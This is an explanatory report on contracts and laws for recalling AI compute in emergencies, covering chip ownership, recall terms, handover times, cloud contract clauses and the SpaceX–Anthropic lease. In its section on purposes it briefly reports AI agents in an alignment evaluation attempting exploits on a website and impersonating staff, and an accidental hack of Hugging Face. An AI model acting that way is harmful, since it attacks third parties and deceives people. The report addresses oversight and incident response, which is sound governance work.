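# Contracts and laws for reallocating AI compute in an emergency

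## What does it mean to recall compute, and when would it be needed?

AI compute means the specialized chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models, and also the work those machines can do. A few companies own most of it, and they have committed most of what they own to customers or to their own research. Recalling compute means taking some of it back from its current user for a limited time, under a right set out beforehand in a contract or law. A government or an AI developer might want such a right to respond to an incident, to test a model that may be dangerous, or to carry out a pause that several developers have agreed on. Electricity companies, defense ministries and health agencies have long held similar rights over power demand, factories and medical stocks, and the record of how those rights have worked is the best available evidence on how a compute recall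 might go.

### Chips, training and inference

The chips, called AI accelerators, are processors specialized for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The leading families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the power draw of one accelerator at around 1,000 watts, and frontier projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Because accelerators differ considerably in computing power, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, after a 2022 Nvidia chip that sold for about $34,000.

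Accelerators are used mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from data, and a large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model for users, with each request a small, separate job. To free up chips, a developer can stop a training run and later restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, whereas users notice immediately when inference is interrupted.

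Frontier AI developers use a large share of their compute for work that users would not miss for a week or two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). So a frontier developer could probably give up a fair amount of compute without cutting off any users, though its research would slow. Some of that research is safety work, which a careless recall would also interrupt.

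*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for targeting hardware, which is that outsiders can detect a large cluster, count its chips and deny a user access to them, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Many of the mechanisms the paper describes are standing controls, such as an international chip registry or limits on how chips connect. A recall is narrower because it is temporary and doesn't change who owns the hardware. The holder, meaning whoever was using the compute when the recall came, also keeps its models and can run them on any other chips it can find.

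### Who controls the chips

Up to four parties have an interest in the same accelerator: the company that owns it, the cloud provider that operates it and rents it out (often the same company), the AI developer that rents it, and the developer's customers. Ownership is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

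Ownership of compute does not show who uses it, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute. The intervals are wide because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips internally.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
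|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centers |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guesses that between 12 and 16 million were operating worldwide at the time, and concludes that the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, and to models for images, audio and biology. This remainder helps with incident response, because a caller (whoever has the right to order a recall) has many holders to choose from, but a pause that covered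 only the five would leave it running.

A model's developer does not always control the chips that run it. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over that compute and so be unable to move it to research. A promise by the developer to surrender compute would not cover those chips. A chip owner can also be constrained if it has leased its chips to a customer for years. For example, Anthropic's share prospectus provides for up to $120.5 billion of spending on SpaceX's compute through 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

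### How scarce compute was in 2026

A government would need a right to recall accelerators in an emergency only if it could not rent enough idle ones that were ready to use. For most of 2026, idle accelerators were not plentiful. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged in April that even this was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. By then, the hourly rental price of a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI.

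Yet a very large block of compute moved from one company to another that same spring without any recall right. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of eightyfold a year. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) recounts that it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, for delivery within the month. The two companies were competitors, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had publicly attacked Anthropic three months earlier. The deal is good evidence that a company can rent compute quickly when the owner has more than it can use, as SpaceX did, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the owner's chips are busy.

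By late November the market may have begun to ease. SpaceX cut rents on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older type, according to an analysts' report summarized in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). SpaceX was already looking for a new tenant for the H200s at about $5 an hour each, with delivery in early 2027. The wait for delivery suggests that there would still be a case for recall rights in a softer market, because available capacity can be weeks away and some emergencies would require it sooner.

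### Three purposes, and how a pause differs

Incident response is the easiest purpose to illustrate because there were cases in 2026. OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter discussed the incident on July 22. In October, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's public website during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Across three events, all involving an outside firm called Trajectory Labs, the agents probed the site and impersonated staff, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that they reached no private data.

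After an incident like this, investigators may want to rerun the agent in a sealed copy of its environment to find out what triggered its behavior, and to search the records of other copies for the same behavior. This work requires accelerators, but an event on the scale of October's would probably require few, and a developer could supply them from its own fleet. The argument for a recall right therefore rests on larger events. Suppose a model turns out to be so good at finding software flaws that hospitals and power companies have to search and repair their own systems before anyone else gets access to the model. They would need a lot of inference at once, when every holder of chips already plans to use them for something else.

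Safety evaluation, the second purpose, is easier to plan for, because a developer knows roughly when a model will be ready for testing and can book compute for the planned tests. A conflict arises when a test reveals something alarming and the evaluators want to run many more trials, or retrain the model to see what it can be made to do, while the developer's product teams are waiting for the same machines. The evaluators may also need a particular kind of compute in a particular place, since copying a dangerous model to somebody else's data center is itself risky.

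Both of these purposes move compute to a new use. A recall right could also support a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop specified AI development at the same time under common terms. A pause requires ending one use of the compute, but not giving the compute to anyone else. The chips could sit idle or keep serving customers. In 2026, prominent people in the industry called for a slowdown of frontier development, so a pause is a plausible purpose.

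In an incident, the party recalling compute cares about what it receives, and 20,000 accelerators of the right type are equally useful from any holder. In a pause, the compute that developers keep is what matters, and a recall that would be generous for incident response would hardly slow a developer down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If a fifth of the larger amount had been recalled, OpenAI would still have had more than three times as much compute as at the end of 2024.

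### What a recall right has to settle

Anyone drafting a recall right, whether in a contract or a law, has to specify five terms: how much compute the holder may recall, how fast, for how long, how often, and on whose order.

The amount of compute to recall is hard to specify. A number of accelerators doesn't specify which chips they are or whether they can work together on one job, and it becomes a smaller share of the total as compute grows. On the estimates just given, 20,000 H100-equivalents were about 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and about 1% at the end of 2025. A percentage adjusts for growth, but someone has to be able to check the total.

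The speed of a recall is its notice period, the time between the order and the moment the compute must be free. A holder with a day's notice can save its work and warn its customers, but may not have time to do either in ten minutes. Limits on duration and frequency let the holder price the risk and plan around it. For example, a company might know that it can lose a fifth of its cluster for at most two weeks, and at most twice a year. If the recall is open-ended, the company can't plan this way, and will either refuse or charge as though it were losing the chips permanently.

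The last term sets out who can recall the compute (the caller) and what event or finding must occur first (the trigger). They belong in one term because the trigger's effect depends on who decides whether it has occurred. If the caller alone decides, the holder has little protection except the caller's restraint. If the holder has to agree, it may block a recall in the situation the right was written for.

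Four arrangements can create such a right. Under an interruptible contract, a customer agrees, usually for a lower price, that the supplier or a third party may cut off its access on stated terms. Under a priority law, a government requires suppliers to fill certain orders before all others, regardless of their existing contracts. A standing reserve is capacity that somebody pays for or pledges before the emergency, a more permanent version of the consortium that lent computing time to COVID-19 researchers in 2020. A developer can also commit to turning over part of its compute to safety work when conditions it set in advance are met.

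### An illustrative cluster

To compare the costs of these routes it helps to have one example to calculate with. Take a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that a developer rents at $3 an hour each, and suppose that a caller recalls 20,000 of them for 14 days. The rent on the recalled part for that time is

20,000 accelerators × $3 × 24 hours × 14 days = $20,160,000,

or $20.2 million. These figures are chosen for the arithmetic and describe no real cluster or proposal.

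They are fairly realistic, though. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertised offers, so $3 lies between the two. Newer chips cost far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in late November. At that price, the same recall would involve $64 million of rent, though the chips would also do more work per hour. A group of 100,000 H100s is roughly what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023, and a small part of what any of the five largest developers uses now.

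Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July through September 2026, so $20.2 million is a little over 1% of its average spending over two weeks. But that figure covers only two weeks' rent for the machines. Interrupting the holder's work can also cause losses, which depend on what the chips were doing when the order came.

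## How quickly can working compute be moved to another use?

The steps that follow a recall order determine how much the holder loses and how long the caller waits for usable compute. The holder must stop its jobs and save their state. The data center's operator must clear the holder's data and credentials off the machines and give the new user access. The new user must then load its software, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and test that everything works. Cloud companies and AI developers have published times for most of these steps, though they measured them during equipment failures, maintenance and ordinary sales. Based on those times, a well-prepared caller could have a large block of accelerators working within an hour or two, while a caller that has prepared nothing could need days or weeks.

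### From the order to useful work

Cloud companies already take machines back at very short notice. They sell spare capacity at a discount, as spot capacity, on the condition that they can reclaim it whenever they need it. Amazon's cloud, AWS, gives two minutes' warning, according to *Spot Instance interruption notices*, and Microsoft gives 30 seconds, according to *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*. Google gives no separate warning by default, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs*. The machine receives a shutdown signal and then has up to 30 seconds, which Google doesn't guarantee. Customers can choose 120 seconds' notice instead, but that option is still in preview. Google gives an hour's notice before maintenance on ordinary rented GPU machines.

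Two minutes can be enough to save a fairly large model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, gives 30 seconds as the time to write a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model to drives inside the machines. A second copy then goes to shared storage in the background. In a recall, the model's user should rely on the second copy, because the operator should erase the drives inside the machines before anyone else uses them.

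Clearing the machines is the slowest step with a published time. AWS rents out reserved groups of accelerators, called Capacity Blocks, for fixed periods. According to *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, AWS starts shutting down the outgoing customer's machines 30 minutes before the reservation ends, or 60 minutes for the linked systems it calls UltraServers, so that it can clean them for the next customer. The cleaning itself may take less time than AWS allows, but these times are for routine handovers between unrelated customers, and many recalls would also move machines between unrelated customers.

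A new user who already has an account can start using compute quickly. AWS customers have been able to start a Capacity Block within minutes since late 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024). One block holds up to 512 GPUs, and a customer can book up to 256 machines across several blocks, or about 2,000 GPUs at eight to a machine. The recall in the running example is ten times that size, at 20,000 accelerators, so the caller couldn't use the ordinary booking system and would have to agree accounts, permissions and network access with the operator beforehand.

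Starting the new job takes longer as the number of chips grows. *LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting a 20-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs took 127 seconds, including 55 to load the checkpoint and 70 to connect the chips and warm them up. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 10 minutes on 98,000 GPUs at Meta. Connecting the chips took about 200 seconds of that, after Meta had rewritten the communication software to shorten that step. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for connecting only 2,048 GPUs, so a caller with standard software might wait much longer than Meta did.

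These times apply only if the model is already stored nearby. A model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, and sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 53 minutes. A caller can avoid that delay by storing a copy at the data center in advance, if it trusts the operator with the model.

Testing has no standard duration. In a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. A faulty machine can return wrong numbers without stopping. This is a particular problem for a safety evaluation, whose purpose is to find out whether a surprising result is real.

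Moving working compute to another use takes an estimated 47 to 77 minutes before any testing: two minutes to stop the current job, 30 to 60 to clean the machines, perhaps five to admit the new user and ten to start the new job. These figures come from different companies, and a first attempt would probably take longer.

### Training runs and inference fleets

In most large training runs, which are synchronous, the chips work on different parts of the same step, exchange their results, and begin the next step together. If one chip drops out, the rest have to wait. A caller that takes 20,000 accelerators out of a 100,000-accelerator run therefore also stops the other 80,000 until engineers have rearranged the model to fit the chips that remain. If they couldn't do that, the 80,000 would sit idle for the full 14 days, and the rent on them would be $80.6 million, four times the rent on the 20,000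 that were taken.

Meta's engineers have demonstrated a way around this, designed to handle hardware failures. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each training its own copy of the model on different data. When they deliberately killed one group, the run stalled for about three minutes, then continued with the other 11 at the same speed per chip. With groups of that size, recalling 20,000 accelerators would mean removing three whole groups, or 24,576 accelerators.

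The effect of a long recall on the model is less clear. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on small models with 256 GPUs, removing up to three groups at once for as long as 4,000 steps, and could not distinguish the finished models from ones trained without interruption. At the large run's pace of 20 seconds a step, 4,000 steps take about 22 hours, and a 14-day recall would last about 60,000 steps.

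An inference fleet is easier to shrink because it consists of many copies of a model, each answering its own requests. A copy has no progress to save, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* allows less than 60 seconds to restart one. Shrinking the fleet does affect customers, and the effect depends on how busy the chips were. If a fleet is 70% busy and loses a fifth of its chips, the rest become 87.5% busy, and users may notice only slower replies. If it is 90% busy before the same loss, the remaining chips can't keep up, and one request in nine has to wait or fail.

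Requests can also go to another data center if it has room. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, cut the power to 80 GPUs in Virginia and had software redirect some requests to an identical cluster near Chicago. The average wait for the first word of a reply rose by about 30 milliseconds in Virginia. But the requests came from a benchmarking tool, and the second cluster had spare GPUs, which a fleet might not have in a tight market.

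### What a sudden stop costs

When a training run stops without warning, it loses everything since its last checkpoint. The stop is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average the run loses half an interval of work. It then loses the time it takes to restart:

loss = accelerators in the job × (half the checkpoint interval + restart time).

Suppose that the 100,000-accelerator run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs 15 minutes to restart. The expected loss is

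100,000 × (15 minutes + 15 minutes) = 50,000 accelerator-hours,

or $150,000 at $3 an hour. In the worst case, a stop just before a save, it is $225,000. These assumptions are close to practice. Meta's large run saved its state every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes, and restarted in up to 10, which gives an expected loss of around 44,000 accelerator-hours.

With enough notice to save a final checkpoint, the first term disappears, and the run loses only the restart (25,000 accelerator-hours, or $75,000) plus any time it spends saving. If saving idles all the chips for two minutes, that adds $10,000. Any further notice saves no more work, but it gives the holder time to prepare a new layout for the chips it will keep. The LiveR software does this while the old layout keeps training, then switches over in seconds. Liu and colleagues designed it to fit a two-minute spot warning, and it falls back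 on the last checkpoint if the chips are withdrawn without warning. However, their test cluster was small, and at Meta's scale connecting the chips alone takes longer than two minutes.

Even the sudden stop costs only $150,000, less than 1% of the $20.2 million of rent on the recalled chips. A run of this size already has to survive frequent interruptions. Meta's engineers expect a hardware or software failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. For a large training run, the notice period matters much less than how long the recall lasts and whether the rest of the run can continue.

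### Trials of data centers that cut their load

Electricity companies also want AI data centers to stop some of their work on request to relieve the grid when demand peaks, and several trials have tested whether data centers can do this. Emerald AI, which makes software for controlling data centers' power use, has run these trials with utilities and chip users through DCFlex, a program of the Electric Power Research Institute.

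*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which took place in Phoenix. The researchers labeled each job by how much slowing its user would tolerate, from none to 50%. When demand on the utility peaked, the software lowered the power limit on some GPUs, paused some jobs and gave others fewer GPUs, but it made no changes to real-time inference. Power use fell over 15 minutes, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

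A later trial in London was harder because some requests came without warning and the software had no information about which jobs would start or finish next. Williams and colleagues report that the software still met all of its more than 200 power targets over five days. For a trial in Oregon, Construction Dive gives the size of the cut, and a company release carried by Latitude Media gives the longest duration.

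| Trial | Chips | Cut in power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 Nvidia A100s | 25% | 3 hours |
| London | 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultras | 30% within 40 seconds; 10–40% in longer tests | 2 to 10 hours in the longer tests |
| Oregon | Nvidia Grace Blackwell Ultras | 20% in simulated weather emergencies | Up to 24 hours |

Emerald AI's staff wrote most of the two papers, but the utilities set the targets, so the results are fairly convincing for clusters of this size. A test is due at a 96-megawatt site in Virginia, which has more than 700 times the power of the London cluster. The partners planned to open the site in late 2026.

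These trials don't prove that an operator can hand chips to someone else. A GPU on a lower power limit runs more slowly, but it still holds its user's data and does its user's work. If every GPU in a cluster slows down, the cluster can use 25% less power without freeing any of them. A data center can also draw less power from the grid by discharging batteries or running its own generators (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*), in which case the chips needn't slow down at all. Pausing jobs is closer to a recall, and the Phoenix software let training jobs save a checkpoint before it suspended them. The trials are therefore good evidence about the first steps of a recall, stopping jobs and saving their progress, but they didn't attempt the later steps, and they lasted hours, while a recall might last weeks.

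### When other chips won't do

A recalled accelerator is useful only if the caller's work can run on it. Software written for Nvidia's GPUs generally needs adapting and retesting before it runs well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and a large model may not fit in the memory of an older chip. This is why AWS customers reserve a named type of machine. If a recall right specifies only a number of H100-equivalents, the caller could receive chips it can't use for weeks.

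The connections between chips also matter. In Meta's network, messages between GPUs in different buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Retraining a dangerous model to see what it can be made to do may therefore require thousands of accelerators in one well-connected block, probably from a single holder. Inference depends less on fast connections, so a caller could assemble the compute for it from many holders who each give up a little.

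Some work can't go to just any data center. A government agency may put classified material only on machines it has cleared and give it only to staff it has cleared, and the law limits where a hospital can send patient records. Clearance takes much longer than any of the technical steps, so the caller has to arrange it before the emergency. The caller also has to arrange in advance for engineers who know how the cluster fails, because a right to use 20,000 accelerators doesn't include them and they may all work for the holder.

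### Minutes, days or weeks

When there are only minutes to respond to an emergency, operators have time to stop a running job but usually not to start someone else's. Stopping the job may be enough if the job itself is the danger. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI system is technically fairly straightforward while it runs only in data centers, but may not be feasible once it has spread widely to personal computers.

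New work can start this fast only when the chips stay with the same user. A developer that moves its research chips to serving its own model doesn't have to clear them for a new user or give anyone else access, and its software is already installed. If hospitals urgently needed a new model to search their systems for flaws, the quickest arrangement would be for the model's developer to run it for them. Otherwise, whoever is requesting compute needs capacity that is already on standby.

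Recalls are best suited to emergencies that last from several hours to a few weeks, because a handover of an hour or two takes up only a small part of that time. A caller that already has accounts, clearances and tested software could use the chips for extra safety trials or a large investigation. Without that preparation, the caller would spend the first days setting up.

If the holder of a recall right can wait several weeks for the chips, it has time to adapt its software and find staff, but it also has time to rent chips instead, as Anthropic did from SpaceX. The recall right is then worth paying for mainly when the owners of suitable chips are using all of them.

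## What rights to take compute back do present contracts contain?

Cloud companies can take accelerators back within two minutes only if they rented them out as spot capacity. Frontier developers rent much of their compute under multi-year contracts, which are far harder to interrupt. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is unusual. Either company can end it on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and Elon Musk has said that SpaceX may also reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. As far as the published terms show, none of these contracts lets a government or any other outsider demand the chips.

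### How companies sell compute

Suppliers sell compute in five main ways, and customers who commit for longer generally get more protection against interruption. The table gives the usual terms, though large customers negotiate their own.

| Type of contract | Who can interrupt it | Notice | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | The customer at any time; the supplier for cause, or by closing the account | Often about 30 days to close an account without cause | The hours it uses |
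| Spot | The supplier, whenever it needs the capacity | 30 seconds to two minutes | The hours it uses, at a discount |
| Capacity reservation | Normally neither side before the end date | The end date is fixed in advance | The whole period, used or not |
| Multi-year take-or-pay | Normally neither side, except after a serious breach | Time for the other side to remedy the breach | An agreed minimum, used or not |
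| Data center dedicated to one tenant | Normally neither side before the lease ends | Set by the lease | Rent for the full term |

Spot capacity is the closest thing to an interruptible contract that cloud companies sell to the public. Advertised discounts reach about 90%, though the price moves with demand, and the supplier owes the customer nothing for an interruption. Because customers can lose spot capacity at any moment, they tend to use it for work that can stop. But spot capacity is what remains after other customers have taken what they want, so there is least of it when compute is scarce. A caller that could recall only spot capacity might then find very little to recall.

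A customer with a capacity reservation pays for a stated amount of capacity at a stated time, whether or not they use it. AWS's Capacity Blocks, which customers pay for in advance, are an example. The capacity is firm, meaning that the supplier may not withdraw it until the reservation ends.

Take-or-pay contracts extend this arrangement over years, for much larger sums. Anthropic disclosed some of the largest in the prospectus for its share offering. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money even if it leaves the capacity idle, but pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the contracts run until 2033 or 2036, and that Anthropic can end one only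 if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

Anthropic has also begun to lease whole facilities, under a program called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic started the program partly because its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors, and it warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs."

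### Suspension, force majeure and government orders

The standard terms of large cloud companies generally let them suspend a customer immediately for endangering the service or breaking the law, and after a warning for failing to pay. They also let the company stop a service when a law or government order requires it. These clauses could stop a dangerous job quickly. They would be much less use to a hospital that needed accelerators from a customer who had done nothing wrong, because nothing would have triggered them.

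A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when an event outside its control prevents it from meeting them. Such clauses often cover government orders. If a government lawfully took 20,000 accelerators, the clause might excuse the cloud company from compensating the tenant. It wouldn't permit the company to hand the accelerators over voluntarily, even for a good cause.

A supplier that took back the chips without a right to recall them would breach the contract. The running example involves only $20.2 million of rent, but under a take-or-pay contract the tenant might argue that the breach was serious enough to end the whole agreement. The supplier could reply that it had remedied the breach by returning the chips after 14 days. A careful supplier would probably not risk a contract worth tens of billions of dollars on that argument.

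Compute can also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2026 plaintiffs asked a court to shut down the gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center, alleging that SpaceX was running them without the required permits. 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reported that this could endanger part of SpaceX's contract with Anthropic. Whether SpaceX would owe Anthropic anything after such an order depends on contract terms that neither company has published.

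### The SpaceX–Anthropic agreement

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was renting Colossus 1, SpaceX's 220,000-GPU data center in Memphis. SpaceX had already moved the training of its own model, Grok, to Colossus 2. SpaceX had also struggled with communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

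The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX filed for its own share offering. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX added in its final prospectus, on June 12, that neither company could give notice in the first three months. It also put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis comparing the two companies' filings. On those figures, Anthropic was paying about $5.27 per GPU-hour for a mix of older and newer chips.

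Musk described the deal differently on X in late May, as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back" if compute became very scarce, though it would give Anthropic a reasonable way out. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* took this to mean that notice could begin only after the 180 days. If that is right, Musk's version conflicts with the June prospectus. But three months in which neither side can give notice, followed by 90 days' notice, also come to about 180 days, so Musk may have been giving the earliest date either company could leave.

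In another post, written around the time of the announcement, Musk said SpaceX had kept a right to take back its chips if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity." The press release didn't mention this right, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract did. The passages that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings don't mention it either. Until someone publishes the contract, the reclaim right, unlike the disclosed 90-day right, rests only on a statement by the supplier's chief executive.

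The 90-day right is also part of why the contract is not public. In May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract. SpaceX replied that this was an ordinary business contract, which a company must file only in certain cases, such as when its business substantially depends on it. SpaceX argued that its business did not depend on this one because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers."

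Since then the deal has grown, and the earliest date either company could exit has moved from early November 2026, under the June terms, to around April 2027. The $120.5 billion ceiling in Anthropic's October prospectus assumes about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. The agreement now has two parts. Neither company can cancel one part until January 2027 and the other until March 2027, and after that either can cancel with 90 days' notice.

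SpaceX now relies heavily on this kind of customer. One unnamed company supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). In November, Musk said that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts of capacity (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*), but analysts described Anthropic giving up its lease on 50,000 older H200 chips. Nobody had reported by then that SpaceX had tried to reclaim any compute on safety grounds.

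### Why a termination right is a poor emergency tool

A 90-day notice period is more than six times as long as the 14-day recall in the running example. If an emergency had begun in November 2026, neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could have ended the agreement until the following spring without the other's consent. A prepared caller can move the chips to another use within hours, so the contract would have caused almost all of the delay.

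Termination is also poorly suited to obtaining a small amount of compute for a short time. A caller might need 20,000 accelerators for only two weeks, but termination ends the agreement. Anthropic would have to replace the lost capacity permanently, and would probably have signed another contract by the time the emergency ended.

The right also serves the supplier, because SpaceX would decide when to use it and would get the chips back for itself. Musk's stated reason for wanting them back was a shortage of compute. In a shortage, SpaceX might need the chips to train Grok or could rent them to someone else at a higher price. Anyone seeking compute in an emergency would be most likely to need it during the same shortage, but the disclosed terms would not give them any of the chips. A government that wanted the chips would have to persuade SpaceX to end the agreement and then rent them from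 SpaceX.

If the contract contains a right to reclaim compute after harm to humanity, using it could be faster. But in his post, Musk didn't define harm or say what evidence SpaceX would need, how much notice it would give, or whether Anthropic could ever get the compute back. Willison (2026), a software developer, presumes in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the wording of the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision."

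A vague trigger has some merit, because nobody can list every dangerous thing an AI system might do, and a narrow definition could exclude the emergency that happens. But SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic would have good reason to suspect SpaceX's motives and ask a court to block the recall. A judge with no definition to apply might take weeks to decide. A broad trigger would be easier to defend if someone other than the supplier had to decide whether it had been met.

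### Why tenants and lenders want firm capacity

Anthropic sells most of its services by usage, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts this with its commitments to buy at least $475 billion of cloud compute, much of which it must pay for regardless of its sales. A recall that interrupted service could therefore drive away customers while most of Anthropic's bills stayed the same. Withdrawing a service can annoy customers even when they get notice. When Musk's AI company gave developers about two weeks' notice that it was retiring several Grok models, one developer, quoted by Willison, wrote that they would never depend on its products again.

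A tenant might accept this risk for a low enough price, but the short-term market doesn't show how low. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the $5.0 billion is close to what SpaceX earned from its largest customer in the same quarter, though neither company connects the two figures in its filing. Anthropic was paying for fast delivery in a tight market, and probably for the freedom to leave. A contract that let only the supplier or a third party interrupt service would not give the tenant that freedom, so the tenant should want a discount.

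A company that borrows to build a data center usually repays the loan out of the rent, so lenders will lend more if a contract guarantees the rent for years. Once both SpaceX agreements can be canceled, a lender could count on only about three months of payments from Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, that is $9.3 billion, less than 8% of the $120.5 billion that Anthropic may eventually spend.

SpaceX can accept this because it has other income, from rocket launches and its Starlink satellite internet service, and had already built Colossus 1. Many suppliers have neither advantage. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He had an interest in saying so, since it made SpaceX look safer than its rivals, but Anthropic's amended prospectus partly supports him. It warned that some suppliers depend on outside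 financing, without which "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments either could be terminated or depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing, facilities or permits.

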